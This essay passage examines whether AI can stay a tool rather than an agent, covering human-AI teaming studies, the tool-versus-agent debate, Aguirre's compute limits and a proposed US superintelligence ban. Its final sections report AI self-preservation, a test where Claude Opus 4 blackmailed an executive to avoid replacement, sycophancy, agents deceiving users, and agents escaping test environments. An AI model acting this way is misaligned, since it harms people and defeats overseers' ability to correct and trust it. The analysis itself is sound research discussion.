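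Checking results can take even longer than making decisions. Macnamara (2026) comments on a study by Jansen and colleagues, who used eight language models to extract data from thousands of published studies, a routine part of reviewing scientific evidence. Together the models took less than an hour to do what would take a person an estimated 6,500 hours or more, over three years of full-time work. But their accuracy ranged from high to low, depending on what they were extracting. Checking just 5% of the data would take a person 325 hours, if checking took as long as extracting. This would give a good estimate of the error rate but leave most of the errors in place.

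Drexler accepts that people will hand over decisions where speed is critical, as in steering a vehicle or intercepting a missile. But he replies that strategic decisions are usually less urgent, and that a system that can make excellent decisions can instead offer people a list of excellent options. He adds that people can approve a fast response in advance. For example, the United States revised its nuclear strategy over decades, although the strategy includes plans for a very swift counterattack.

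His second reply is that people can stay out of the fastest part of the work. He thinks basic research on better algorithms needs little supervision, so people can concentrate on what the resulting systems do in the world. He also thinks supervising these applications is part of the job, because a designer who doesn't ask what the customer wants will probably build the wrong thing.

These replies work fairly well for the drug. A trial that follows patients for two years takes two years whoever designed it, so an AGI would have to wait too. The replies work less well where thousands of moderately important decisions arise every hour. Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, think that companies intend to run AI agents too fast and on too large a scale for people to do all the monitoring. They also point out that many automated decisions, each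 low in risk, can add up to a large risk that nobody approved.

### Knowing what to ask

People can use a narrow tool only for a question someone has thought of. AlphaFold doesn't help a biologist who hasn't realised that a protein's shape matters. Critics of the narrow approach say that without a general AI, we wouldn't know which specialised AIs to create.

One reply is that an AGI with roughly human intelligence would, by definition, not be much better than a person at finding good questions. This is true of a single AGI working at human speed, but a company could run thousands of copies day and night in fields where only a handful of people work. Even if each copy's ideas were no better than a good graduate student's, together they might find many questions that nobody had got round to asking. The reply fails completely for a superintelligence, which might think of questions that no person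 would.

Drexler would let AI services suggest research questions. A service could read the literature and list unexplained results, and people would choose which to pursue. This seems likely to work. But a service that can spot unexplained results in any field has to know about every field, so it would be a general tool. If people need such a service to find questions, then they can't do the work of a general machine with narrow tools alone.

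### Ideas that join two fields

Some discoveries depend on connecting facts that no single specialist knows all of. One person may have to know them all to notice the connection, in which case a group of separate experts would miss it.

Miehling and colleagues give the example of a child who learns what "round" means from the look of a curve, the feel of a smooth surface and the movement of tracing a circle. The brain combines these signals into an idea that belongs to no single sense. If three separate services handled sight, touch and movement, and passed on only their conclusions, they might lose the pattern that links the signals.

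But people often make such connections together. In the late 1970s, the geologist Walter Alvarez wanted to know how long it had taken for a thin layer of clay to form around the time the dinosaurs died out. His father Luis, a physicist, suggested measuring its iridium, a metal that arrives slowly in dust from space. Two chemists, Frank Asaro and Helen Michel, found far more iridium than dust could have supplied. In 1980 the four, none of whom had all the necessary expertise, proposed that an asteroid had hit the Earth.

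Drexler makes a similar point about organisations, which can do things far beyond any individual because they divide up knowledge and work. The Alvarez team could divide them up because its members could talk to one another, so Luis could understand why the clay mattered without being a geologist. A protein predictor can't join such a conversation, so people using narrow tools have to make every connection themselves. That may be enough when a few experts can meet, but not when the relevant facts are scattered over thousands of papers in fields whose researchers don't normally interact.

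### An agent made of parts

In the drug development table, there are people between the steps, but a company could connect the services directly. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents Drexler's proposal as services connected like this, with the outputs of some becoming the inputs of others. Each service has limited resources and a short-term goal, but together they can be very capable.

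Miehling and colleagues argue that such a system can be more of an agent than any of its parts. They say a system has "functional agency" if it chooses actions that serve an objective, represents how actions lead to outcomes, and adapts when that relationship changes. A thermostat doesn't qualify because it has no model of outcomes and always behaves the same way. A self-driving car meets all three conditions to some degree.

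We can apply this definition to steps 3 and 4 of the drug example. One service predicts how well each molecule will bind. A second chooses the molecules with the best predictions and sends them to a laboratory robot. A third retrains the predictor on the results. The predictor doesn't choose actions, the second service has no model, and the third only adjusts the first. But if they run in a loop, the whole system chooses experiments, predicts what they will achieve and changes its behaviour when it is wrong, so it is a narrow agent even though none of its parts is an agent.

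Goals can also drift when AI agents delegate tasks to each other. In an example from Miehling and colleagues, one agent divides up a task and gives part of it to another. Each agent chooses only how to do what it has been told, but together they have also chosen one of their own goals. As the chain of agents gets longer, the original human request constrains the last agent's actions less.

Miehling and colleagues say that developers have to create the conditions for this kind of emergence. They argue largely by analogy with human psychology, and the agents they have in mind, language models with tools, are much more flexible than a binding predictor. Three narrow services in a loop can pursue only goals that their inputs and outputs can express. The danger seems greater for a collection that can also develop new services, because it could extend its own abilities.

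Von Wendt and Drexler both defend the narrow approach, but von Wendt accepts that interacting narrow AIs might form something like an AGI, and Drexler says the conditions for avoiding agent-like behaviour need further study. Alexander (2019), in *Review of Eric Drexler, Reframing Superintelligence*, adds that people might deliberately misuse the services. The most obvious safeguard is to keep a person between the steps, but this slows the system down, and companies may have commercial reasons to remove the person.

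### Do people and AI work well together?

The third step of the argument assumes that people can combine their own judgement with a machine's. Researchers have tested this many times, mostly on small tasks. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviews 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone, and people working with the AI, which gave 370 comparisons in total.

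Vaccaro and colleagues distinguish two ways a combination of people and AI can succeed. It shows *augmentation* if it does better than people alone, and *synergy* if it does better than either people or the AI alone. They measured each with Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores (the standard deviation). If a test has a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points.

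On average, the combinations did much better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.23).

The average hides large differences between tasks:

| Comparisons | Combination against the better of the two alone (*g*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Choosing between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
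| Creating something, such as a text or an image | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| AI better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| People better than AI | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |

Adding a person to an AI therefore tended to hurt performance when the AI was better at the task, and to help when the person was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, who used an AI that was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI's help, which was four percentage points below the AI alone. When identifying birds in pictures, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI's help.

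The likely explanation is that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI has made a mistake. If people and AI made their errors independently, at least one of them would be correct on 88% of the hotel reviews and 95% of the birds. People who always knew whether to trust themselves or the AI could reach those scores. The bird-watchers came fairly close, while the people reading reviews scored lower than the AI alone.

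This counts against the third step of the argument, because it suggests that people add least where their tools are strongest. It is also likely to matter more as AI improves. The experiments ended in 2023, and AI may since have overtaken people at tasks they were then better at. By 2026, for example, general models were getting full marks at the maths olympiad, so a human partner could not have raised their score.

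But the experiments mostly tested a different arrangement from the one in the drug example. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer, so both did the same job, whereas von Wendt and Drexler want people and machines to do different jobs. Only three of the 106 experiments assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance. Their average effect was slightly positive (*g* = 0.22), but the confidence interval runs from −0.42 to 0.87, so we can conclude very little from it. Vaccaro and colleagues also had to leave out any task that people and AI could do only together. That would rule out work like AlphaFold's, because nobody could measure how well a biologist would do its part alone for 200 million proteins.

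The experiments also measured only performance, which isn't the only reason to involve a person. A machine may score a patient's refusal of a drug as a mistake, but that doesn't mean the machine should decide. There is often no agreed way to score the decisions about money, risk and consent in the table.

### Learning when to trust a tool

More recent work suggests that the experiments may have underestimated people. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same studies and found that participants usually had very little chance to learn. A typical experiment was a single session of 30 questions, with no practice, and participants never found out which answers were right. Someone who works with a tool for years would know much more about its weaknesses.

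Only 10 of the 74 studies told participants the right answers. Average synergy was slightly positive in comparisons with this feedback (*g* = 0.12) and slightly negative in those without it (*g* = −0.17), though neither figure is clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers, with a *g* of 0.30 when participants got feedback and −0.31 when they didn't. Explanations may make answers more persuasive whether or not the answers are right, and so help only people who can find out how often the AI is wrong.

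This evidence is still weak. Berger and colleagues only reanalysed old experiments, none of which varied the feedback while keeping everything else the same, so the studies with feedback may have differed from the others in other ways. In three studies with more detailed data, participants learned to follow an AI that was better than they were, as long as they had useful information about its reliability. Following the AI more often would bring their scores closer to its score, but can't by itself raise them above it.

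The Swedish breast-screening trial, published in 2026, is a more realistic test because the radiologists used the software in their ordinary work over many months. They found more cancers with it than without it, which is augmentation in Vaccaro and colleagues' terms. No group of women had their scans read by the software alone, so we can't tell from the trial whether there was synergy.

According to Berger and colleagues, feedback is of little use unless it is quick and accurate. In drug development, its speed and accuracy vary greatly from step to step. A chemist who picks a molecule in step 3 may learn within weeks whether it binds, and can soon get a sense of when to overrule the software. The people who choose the target protein in step 1 may wait ten years to find out whether they were right, and by then the software they used will be long out of date.

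## Will AI systems stay tools or be turned into agents?

Developers have already turned their most capable general models into agents, and competition gives them strong reasons to continue. People can still use the same models as tools. A society could in principle use only tools, but it would need ways to distinguish tools from agents and to stop rivals from using agents.

### Karnofsky's forecast and Yudkowsky's reply

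Karnofsky argued in 2012 that tools should be "our default picture of how AGI will work", for two main reasons. Practically all software could run as a tool, and usually did, even as programs overtook people in one field after another. He also suspected, with less confidence, that intelligence involves listing and scoring possible actions before carrying any out, so programmers could leave out the last step.

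Some people had told Karnofsky that AGI would probably come from a program that rewrites its own code, and that such a program would have to be an agent. He replied that people could run the process for a fixed number of rounds and have a better tool at the end. Others said that a system needs to gather data to score its options well, and that gathering data is already a kind of action. He answered that a tool could ask for the data it lacked. Over time, people could stop reviewing particular steps once they had seen them work as intended.

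That last answer fairly describes how a tool becomes an agent. Skipping any one review is a small and sensible change, but after enough of them the system is gathering data and acting on it without human approval.

Karnofsky also considered that people might build agents to gain power before rival teams did. He thought that anyone who did so would be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety out of greed, and that the remedy was security measures to prevent the launch of unsafe agents. This seems to assume that such people would be exceptions. He said less about what would happen if ordinary customers wanted agents and most of an industry supplied them.

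In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, Yudkowsky disputed the claim about software. A computer moves data around in memory without its owner's approval, and a car adjusts its fuel mix without the driver's. Trading programs place orders within microseconds. People notice the programs that offer suggestions because those are the ones they look at. Yudkowsky thought that most software acts without approval because human advice usually isn't worth getting. He observed that AI programmers were more excited about self-driving cars than about route planners, and Waymo's millions of driverless miles suggest he was right about where developers would put their effort.

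He also objected to the sketch of a program that scores every possible action and reports the best. No program can do this for hard problems. Even for the Rubik's Cube, researchers took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that could solve every position in 20. A planner that did better than people at such problems would have to do original research and write its own code, so it would be much more complicated than a program that ranks a list.

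Displaying the answer is also hard. If someone asks Deep Blue why it recommends a move, the full answer is a tree of billions of positions. A more advanced tool would have to choose what to tell the user, and if it did so by predicting how the user would react, each explanation would be an action aimed at a result. Google Maps doesn't have this problem because its display format is fixed. The problem is harder to avoid with language models, because the same network produces both the plan and the explanation, and developers train it partly on people's ratings of its answers.

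### Why agents are faster and cheaper

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen extends the point about cost into a general argument that agents are better than tools at getting things done and can become more intelligent.

The first advantage comes partly from speed. A fast program can spend most of its time waiting for people, so the faster it gets, the more its owner gains by removing them from the process. Eventually the owner may prefer a worse program that runs alone to a better one that has to wait.

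Falling computing costs have a similar effect. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the cost of the computing needed for a fixed AI task is falling at least fourfold each year. At a fourfold rate, a task that now takes an agent $100 of computing would take 39 cents of computing after four years. If a person still spends an hour checking the result for $50, checking rises from a third of the total cost to 99%, which gives the company using the agent much more reason to reduce it.

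People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", a person and a program play as a team. According to Gwern, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players chose among moves the program suggested. From about 2007, wins increasingly came from human mistakes that the opposing program could exploit, including clicks on the wrong square. People now contribute mostly by preparing openings before the game. Vaccaro and colleagues similarly found, in a review of experiments, that adding a person tended to hurt performance when the AI was better at the task.

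Supervision can also weaken while formally remaining in place. Drivers who always follow a navigation app may lose the ability to notice when it is wrong. Gwern's military example is the US drone programme, which grew so quickly that the Air Force struggled to find enough pilots to oversee the aircraft. Officials had insisted that a person would always decide whether to fire, but by 2019 Pentagon papers were discussing autonomous weapons that people could only audit afterwards.

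Gwern's last economic point is that customers want results. Someone who asks for directions usually wants to arrive, and would be happy not to drive at all. This is true of many tasks, but people value making some decisions themselves, such as which medical treatment to choose.

Gwern accepts that regulation, unusual situations and the fear of rare disasters can slow the change from tools to agents. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, for example, at least one radiologist read every examination, even though the software saved a lot of work. Tools may last a long time in fields where the law or a profession requires a person to be involved. But in trading or software development, a company that keeps people in the process can lose business to one that doesn't.

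### Why agents may learn better

Gwern's argument about intelligence depends on using the word "action" very broadly, to include any choice a system makes about what to compute or what to learn from, even if nothing outside the computer changes.

A system makes some of these choices while working out a single answer. It can focus on the most relevant parts of the input, which is roughly what the "attention" mechanism in language models does. It can also spend longer on hard questions than on easy ones, or look something up in a database.

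Other choices happen during training. A network that has seen 99 photographs of dogs and one of a cat will learn little from another dog. If it can choose its next example, it should ask for a cat. The savings can be very large, as we can see by imagining a chemist who wants to know at what temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees a new alloy melts:

- If the chemist tests 1,000 samples at random temperatures, the gap between the hottest sample that stayed solid and the coolest that melted will be about two degrees on average.
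- If the chemist starts at 500 degrees and each time tests the middle of the remaining range, ten tests narrow the gap to less than one degree.

Gwern cites theoretical results with the same pattern. In a simple problem, the number of examples needed to reach an error rate of ε is proportional to 1/ε for a learner that receives random examples and to log(1/ε) for one that chooses its examples.

A system can also help to design a better system, by trying out different network structures and training settings and keeping those that work.

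Finally, a system can act in an environment and learn from what happens. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in a collection of human games, which made it about as good as a professional. It became superhuman by playing against itself, which let it explore positions that never came up in the human games. For some tasks, acting may be the only practical way to start. A robot arm that moves at random will almost never pick anything up, so a recording of its movements would contain almost no successes to learn from. An agent can try its best guess, see how close it came, and try something slightly better.

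Experts rarely make terrible mistakes, so records of their behaviour contain few examples of what to do after one. A tool trained only on such records may do well in routine use and fail badly outside it.

Gwern also offers a short proof that agents are at least as intelligent as tools. An agent can choose to only answer questions, so it can match any tool when acting doesn't help and beat it when acting does. But the proof applies to the best agent that anyone could train. A real agent has to learn when acting is worthwhile, and Gwern concedes that the proof assumes the agent has enough data to learn this.

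A system that learns by acting doesn't have to work as an agent afterwards. Developers can let a Go program play itself millions of times, then release it as a program that suggests moves to a person. It would be a tool by Karnofsky's definition and would keep everything it had learned from self-play. Much of Gwern's second argument is therefore about how developers should train a system, and they could still sell the result as a tool.

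The argument is stronger when the useful data can come only from the outside world. Living cells, unlike Go, have no perfect simulator, so a drug-design system that chooses and runs its own laboratory experiments could learn faster than one that has to wait for a chemist to approve each of them. In such fields, tool AIs may end up less capable than agents as well as slower.

### What later training methods bore out

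Chatbots did not at first fit Gwern's argument well. Their developers trained them mainly to predict text that people had written, and the models did not select their own training data. Chatbots still became far more general than AlphaGo or any other game-playing agent. Gwern had not claimed that trial and error was enough, since he had called reinforcement learning "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch". But for several years the most general AI systems were tools trained on a fixed data set, as Karnofsky might have expected.

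Text prediction also produced something like agency in a different way. People with goals wrote much of the text, so a model that predicts it well can imitate someone with goals. Gwern thought the possibility that a tool might contain its own planning processes was mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could imitate an agent.

Later methods have supported his view more clearly. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 and o3 to reason at length before answering. When o3 checks one program by writing another, it chooses how to use computation. Genewein and colleagues consider this kind of extra computation an important improvement, but say its benefits level off fairly quickly in current models.

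The idea that systems should choose or make their own training data also has some support. Genewein and colleagues think AI is plausibly already producing better data for the next generation of models. If developers run out of good human text, they add, it may be possible to train models on their own interactions with simulations and the real world. That would move training closer to what Gwern described. His claim about systems that design their successors has had the least time to be tested, since the automation of AI research has "only just begun", according to Genewein and colleagues.

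### From chatbots to agents

In 2023, the online discussion *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* compared the two forecasts with the early chatbots. One participant credited Karnofsky with more or less foreseeing the boom in generative AI, but thought Gwern's forecast was proving more accurate because companies were turning chatbots into agents as fast as they could. Another suggested that getting such an agent to do what its user intends was, with some caveats, about as hard as stating that intention in plain English.

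If so, this helps explain why the change came quickly. Karnofsky's sketch included a step that turned the user's request into a scoring function, and nobody in 2012 knew how to write such a function for every kind of request. By the time of the change, chatbots could interpret most requests sensibly, so a developer who wanted an agent mainly had to connect the model to software tools and let it keep going.

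The Remote Labor Index measures how often such agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as the human professionals who were paid to do them. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent did so on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both its Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

These projects are a good test of agency because the client hands over a whole job and gets back finished work. But even the best agent falls short on nearly six projects in ten, so for now an agent can save clients much of the work of doing a project, but they still have to check the results. The index also measures what agents can do, so a rise in it doesn't show that people are using AI as an agent more often. The same model may suggest a recipe to one customer and work overnight on another's software.

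Genewein and colleagues accept that a system could be superhuman without being an agent. It might only answer questions, pursue only immediate rewards, or explain what it observes without trying to change it, as in Yoshua Bengio's proposal for a "Scientist AI". They still expect the systems with the most impact to be fully autonomous agents, because people will be under economic and practical pressure to reduce human oversight. This is a judgement by researchers at a company that is developing agents, but considerations of speed and cost support it.

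They also point out that a system that answers questions in a persistent world is a limited kind of agent whose actions are text. Gwern gives the example of Google Maps, which Karnofsky had also used. It only displays routes, but many drivers follow them. If it sends them all down the same quiet street, the street fills up and everyone may arrive later than before.

Karnofsky predicted that tool AI was possible, would come first, and would remain the default. The first two claims have held up fairly well, but the third has done worse, since developers began turning chatbots into agents almost as soon as the chatbots worked.

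### Aguirre's plan to close the gates

If companies won't stop at tools by themselves, governments would have to make them. Aguirre wants governments to "close the gates" to AI that combines high intelligence, generality and autonomy, mainly by limiting computation. He would start with two limits:

- No more than 10^27 FLOP in total may go into any output of a model, including all the computation used to train it. (A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single step of arithmetic.)
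- No model may run at more than 10^20 FLOP per second.

When Aguirre proposed these limits in March 2025, the training limit was higher than the compute any developer had used to train a model. Developers would also have to report any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP or running at more than 10^18 FLOP per second. That reporting speed is roughly the speed of 1,000 NVIDIA H100 chips, and the speed limit is equivalent to about 100,000 of them.

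If a developer trains a small model on a large one's answers, the small model's total computation includes the computation that went into the large one. Otherwise, a company could train a forbidden model in private and sell only the small tools made from it.

The chips would help enforce the limits. Only one company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and another, TSMC, makes the vast majority of the chips used for AI. Manufacturers could build in secure hardware that stops a chip from working unless it regularly receives permission. Response time could also show roughly where a chip is. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies to a signal within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the sender.

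Aguirre would regulate systems below the limits according to how many of the three properties they have to a strong degree. Many of the rules rely on a "safety case", a documented argument that a system is safe enough for its intended use.

| Tier | Systems | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Strong in none of the three | No requirements | No requirements |
| 1 | Strong in one | No requirements | Depends on the risk and use; may need an approved safety case |
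| 2 | Strong in two | Register with the national authority | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case that guarantees a limit on the risk of major harm, plus an off switch that nobody can remove |
| 4 | Above either computing limit | Prohibited unless countries agree to raise the limit | Prohibited on the same terms |

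Because such rules take years to pass, Aguirre would start with liability. Developers of systems that are strong in all three properties would face strict liability, and have to pay for any harm even if nobody could show they had been careless. Executives could be personally liable for gross negligence, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. A developer could avoid strict liability by showing that its system is weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable, or that it used at most a tenth of the computation allowed. Aguirre hopes companies would then choose not to build AGI until they could make it safe. But he doesn't think liability is enough to prevent disasters so large that a company might be unable to pay for them.

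The plan's main attraction is that regulators can measure computation. But Aguirre admits that computation is only a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk. The limits would also go out of date. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance falls about threefold each year. If that continued, developers could match a 10^27 FLOP model five years later with about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is less than the amount Aguirre would require them to report. He accepts that the limits will get harder to maintain and defends them partly as a way to gain time.

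The three properties are much harder to measure. Aguirre counts MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned several board games and Atari video games, as strong in generality, but not AlphaFold. A regulator might reasonably ask why a set of games is broad enough. Autonomy is even harder to measure because his test covers any system that people can "easily" turn into one that does complex tasks without much oversight, and they can do this to almost any capable chatbot by adding software.

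Aguirre acknowledges in a footnote that it may be hard to make a very general and capable system that people can't easily turn into an autonomous one. He suggests training models to be poor at planning, or to avoid questions about what to do. A developer would then have to make its product worse to keep it a tool, and customers might well prefer a competitor's.

The best models of late 2026 probably belong in tier 3 by Aguirre's tests. They are general, they match human experts across many subjects, and they can finish some freelance projects alone. A government that adopted his plan now would have to regulate or withdraw systems that people already use.

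The plan also depends heavily on what other countries do. If only one country adopted the limits, companies elsewhere could sell faster and cheaper agents, and rival armies could use them. Aguirre agrees that stopping alone is very difficult. He proposes that the United States pause first, while making clear that it might resume if others refused to follow. The United States, China and other countries that make advanced chips would then set up an international agency to check compliance, and would restrict chip exports to countries that stayed out.

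Genewein and colleagues are doubtful about this kind of agreement, and call shared international rules an "elusive, perhaps unrealistic" target. They argue that competition between states favours those that adopt powerful technologies, whether or not this makes people better off. Aguirre replies that a race to superintelligence is not worth winning, because the winner would not control what it had built. Governments that believe him have a selfish reason to stop, but those that think they could keep control will expect to fall behind if they accept his limits.

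Stopping at tools would have a drawback even if everyone complied. Aguirre concedes that cures for diseases would take longer, and calls this "a real cost". He thinks the delay is worth accepting because people can build AGI later if they learn to do it safely, and almost everyone would still benefit. People who are seriously ill now have more reason to disagree, since many of them would die before those benefits arrived.

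### A tool pathway to 2035

"Tool AI Pathway", by Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers of the nonprofit Foresight Institute, describes a scenario running to 2035 in which people choose to develop powerful AI systems that remain controllable and have limited agency. It explores whether such systems could provide many of the benefits that people expect from AGI. Petrini and Erkers interviewed researchers from universities, AI companies and nonprofits, including Aguirre.

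Nearly all the experts interviewed for the project preferred a future with tool AI, at least for the near term. A reader found this surprising, because only one person out of 39 had voted to ban AI agents in a survey he ran on the Effective Altruism Forum, though he noted that his survey implied a permanent ban. A member of the project replied that the experts mostly saw tools as an interim solution that would let society develop AGI later, when it was better prepared. There may therefore be much more support for delaying agents than for giving them up.

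Foresight Institute also worked with the forecasting website Metaculus to publish questions about milestones in the scenario, and offered $5,000 in prizes for the best comments. Forecasting questions are a useful way to test a scenario because they need outcomes that people can check. If the milestones don't happen, we will have reason to think the world is on a different path.

But "limited agency" is too vague to serve as a legal limit, and forecasts can show only whether the world is moving towards tools, not whether a particular product is one. A scenario also carries no penalties, so a company that ignored it could sell agents to everyone who wanted them, and the companies that kept to tools would have to hope that customers valued control enough to accept slower work. The pathway is most useful as a description of a goal, and reaching that goal would still require something like Aguirre's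 limits.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a stricter US law amid calls from industry and government for a pause on the most advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Congress has not passed the bill.

Sanders's proposal would ban anyone from developing or deploying artificial superintelligence. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency was running and had set rules for reviewing models. Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026).

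*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence in two ways. A system qualifies if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or if people can easily modify it to do so. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government.

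The first definition is closer to what most researchers call AGI, since it only requires a system to match people. It also doesn't mention autonomy, so Karnofsky's tool-AGI, which would answer questions better than any person and never act, would be illegal. Waymo's software would be legal, although it drives cars by itself, because it does only one thing. The bill therefore mainly distinguishes narrow systems from general ones, and would ban some of the most useful tools along with the agents.

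That line would be hard to apply to the uneven abilities of current models. A court might have to decide whether a model that solves olympiad problems but sometimes miscounts coffee mugs matches human performance over a "broad range". It would by the standard of Chen and colleagues, who think current language models already have human-level intelligence. The second definition is no easier to test, because nobody can safely run the full experiment. Regulators would have to infer the ability from smaller tests, such as whether a model can deceive people or break into computers.

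The bill also bans systems with certain "precursor" traits, which its sponsors regard as steps towards superintelligence. In Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), Del Schlangen objects that AI already in use has these traits by the sponsors' own account. The bill would then punish people for today's systems because of what later ones might do. Supporters could reply that a ban has to take effect before a dangerous system exists, so it will catch some systems that have done no harm. That is a reasonable defence of a pause but a weaker one of long prison sentences, since developers need to know in advance which systems are illegal.

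The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus often criticizes AI companies, but he opposes the bill. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) says that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for several years, and that the United States needs an AI agency. He objects to a permanent, unilateral ban. Sanders has called for a global pause, and the bill's summary also covers international agreements and export controls. But until other countries agreed, their developers could keep building general models while American developers could not. Those countries would gain better tools as well as better agents, so the United States would give up more under this bill than under a rule that restricted only autonomy.

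In November, Casar said that a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason. Such a ban would not affect existing chatbots and most agents. It would still need a clear threshold, because AI can contribute to its successors by doing anything from writing a few lines of code or preparing training data to running a whole research project. A company abroad that ignored the ban could improve its models faster, and its advantage might grow with each generation.

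## What dangers does general capability add?

The bill that Sanders and Casar proposed would ban general systems even if they never acted on their own. That makes most sense if generality is dangerous in itself. A general system that only answers questions is dangerous mainly because of what people might do with the answers. But generality makes an autonomous system considerably more dangerous, and it makes any system harder to test, because nobody can check its behaviour on every kind of task.

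### Instrumental goals

An instrumental goal is one that helps to achieve another goal. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio explains in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026) that staying in operation, learning about the world and gaining control over it would help with almost any goal. In Stuart Russell's example, a robot that has to fetch coffee can't do so if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent this even though nobody told it to protect itself.

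We can roughly estimate how many goals favour a machine staying on. Suppose a machine can end up in ten situations. It is off in one of them, and it can reach the other nine only by staying on. If we choose its goal by ranking the ten situations at random, being off will come top one time in ten, so nine goals in ten favour staying on. With 1,000 situations, 999 goals in 1,000 do. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved more general results of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021).

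The argument applies only to a system that can represent the relevant situations. A chess engine represents only the board, so it cannot consider the computer's power supply, and no chess move would protect it. A general model has learned about power supplies, owners and budgets. Breadth supplies this knowledge, but autonomy matters more, because a system that only answers the current question gains nothing by staying on. The system also needs enough ability to find a plan that works.

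The calculation has the same weakness as the No Free Lunch theorem. It counts every possible goal equally, but developers don't choose goals at random. They could train a robot to fetch coffee and also to let people switch it off.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why this may not be enough. Developers may specify a goal that allows an interpretation nobody intended, much as a law can have loopholes. Or the system may learn a goal that matches the intended one throughout training but differs from it afterwards. Bengio adds that models learn first from human writing, in which self-preservation is a constant theme, so they may imitate that self-preservation whatever their later training rewards.

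### Harmless skills in combination

Reading email, working out what matters to people and writing persuasively are useful skills. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic tested how models might use them together. A model managing a fictional company's email learned from the messages that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail the executive in 96% of runs.

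Anthropic designed the scenario to leave the model few other ways to avoid being replaced, so the figure is weak evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use. But the model didn't need any special training in blackmail, whereas a spam filter processing the same messages could only have sorted them.

Testing can't cover every combination of a system's skills. A system with 10 skills has 45 possible pairs, while one with 100 has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. Most combinations are harmless or useless, but testers don't know in advance which ones are dangerous.

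Bengio and colleagues list several separate ways to reduce the risk, and the email scenario illustrates them:

- Developers can narrow the system's knowledge. A model that knew nothing about human relationships would not see why an affair mattered.
- They can limit its actions. A model that could label messages but not send any could not make a threat.
- They can shorten its planning horizon. A model that considered only the immediate effect of each message would have no use for a threat that paid off hours later.
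- They can have another AI check each action before it happens.

When a system can combine several kinds of expertise into a plan for a crime, the danger comes from its generality. Autonomy determines whether the system carries out the plan itself. Removing autonomy helps less if the user is willing to carry out the plan, so a chatbot that only explains it could be nearly as dangerous as an agent.

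### Misleading the people in charge

A system that understands what its supervisors look for can produce work that satisfies them even when it is wrong. It can do this without planning to deceive anyone. As Bengio points out, developers train chatbots partly on human approval, and people often rate answers they want to hear more highly than true ones, so chatbots learn to flatter. An image classifier can also mislead people by making mistakes, but it can't adapt its mistakes to what a particular person believes.

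*Documented AI Agent Incidents* describes more serious cases. In 25 of them, an agent both went beyond what it was supposed to do and deceived someone. In five, it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. But no agent took effective steps to disable a monitor or erase the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. The collection doesn't show how common such behaviour is, because it doesn't count the times agents behaved well.

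AI agents have also left the test environments that were supposed to contain them. Bengio expects such behaviour to worsen as capabilities grow, unless developers change how they train their most advanced models.

Breadth helps a system understand its overseers, and autonomy gives it more to hide from them, but whether it can deceive them depends mostly on its ability. An expert can catch a weak model's false claim by checking it, but a model that knows much more than the expert could choose a false claim too hard for the expert to check.

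### One system in many jobs

When a machine takes over one kind of work, people can move to work that the machine can't do. A general system might be able to do the new jobs too. To replace people this way, it would need to be good enough and cheap enough in many occupations at once, and autonomous enough that nobody had to do most of the job alongside it. It would not have to misbehave or be better than the best people.

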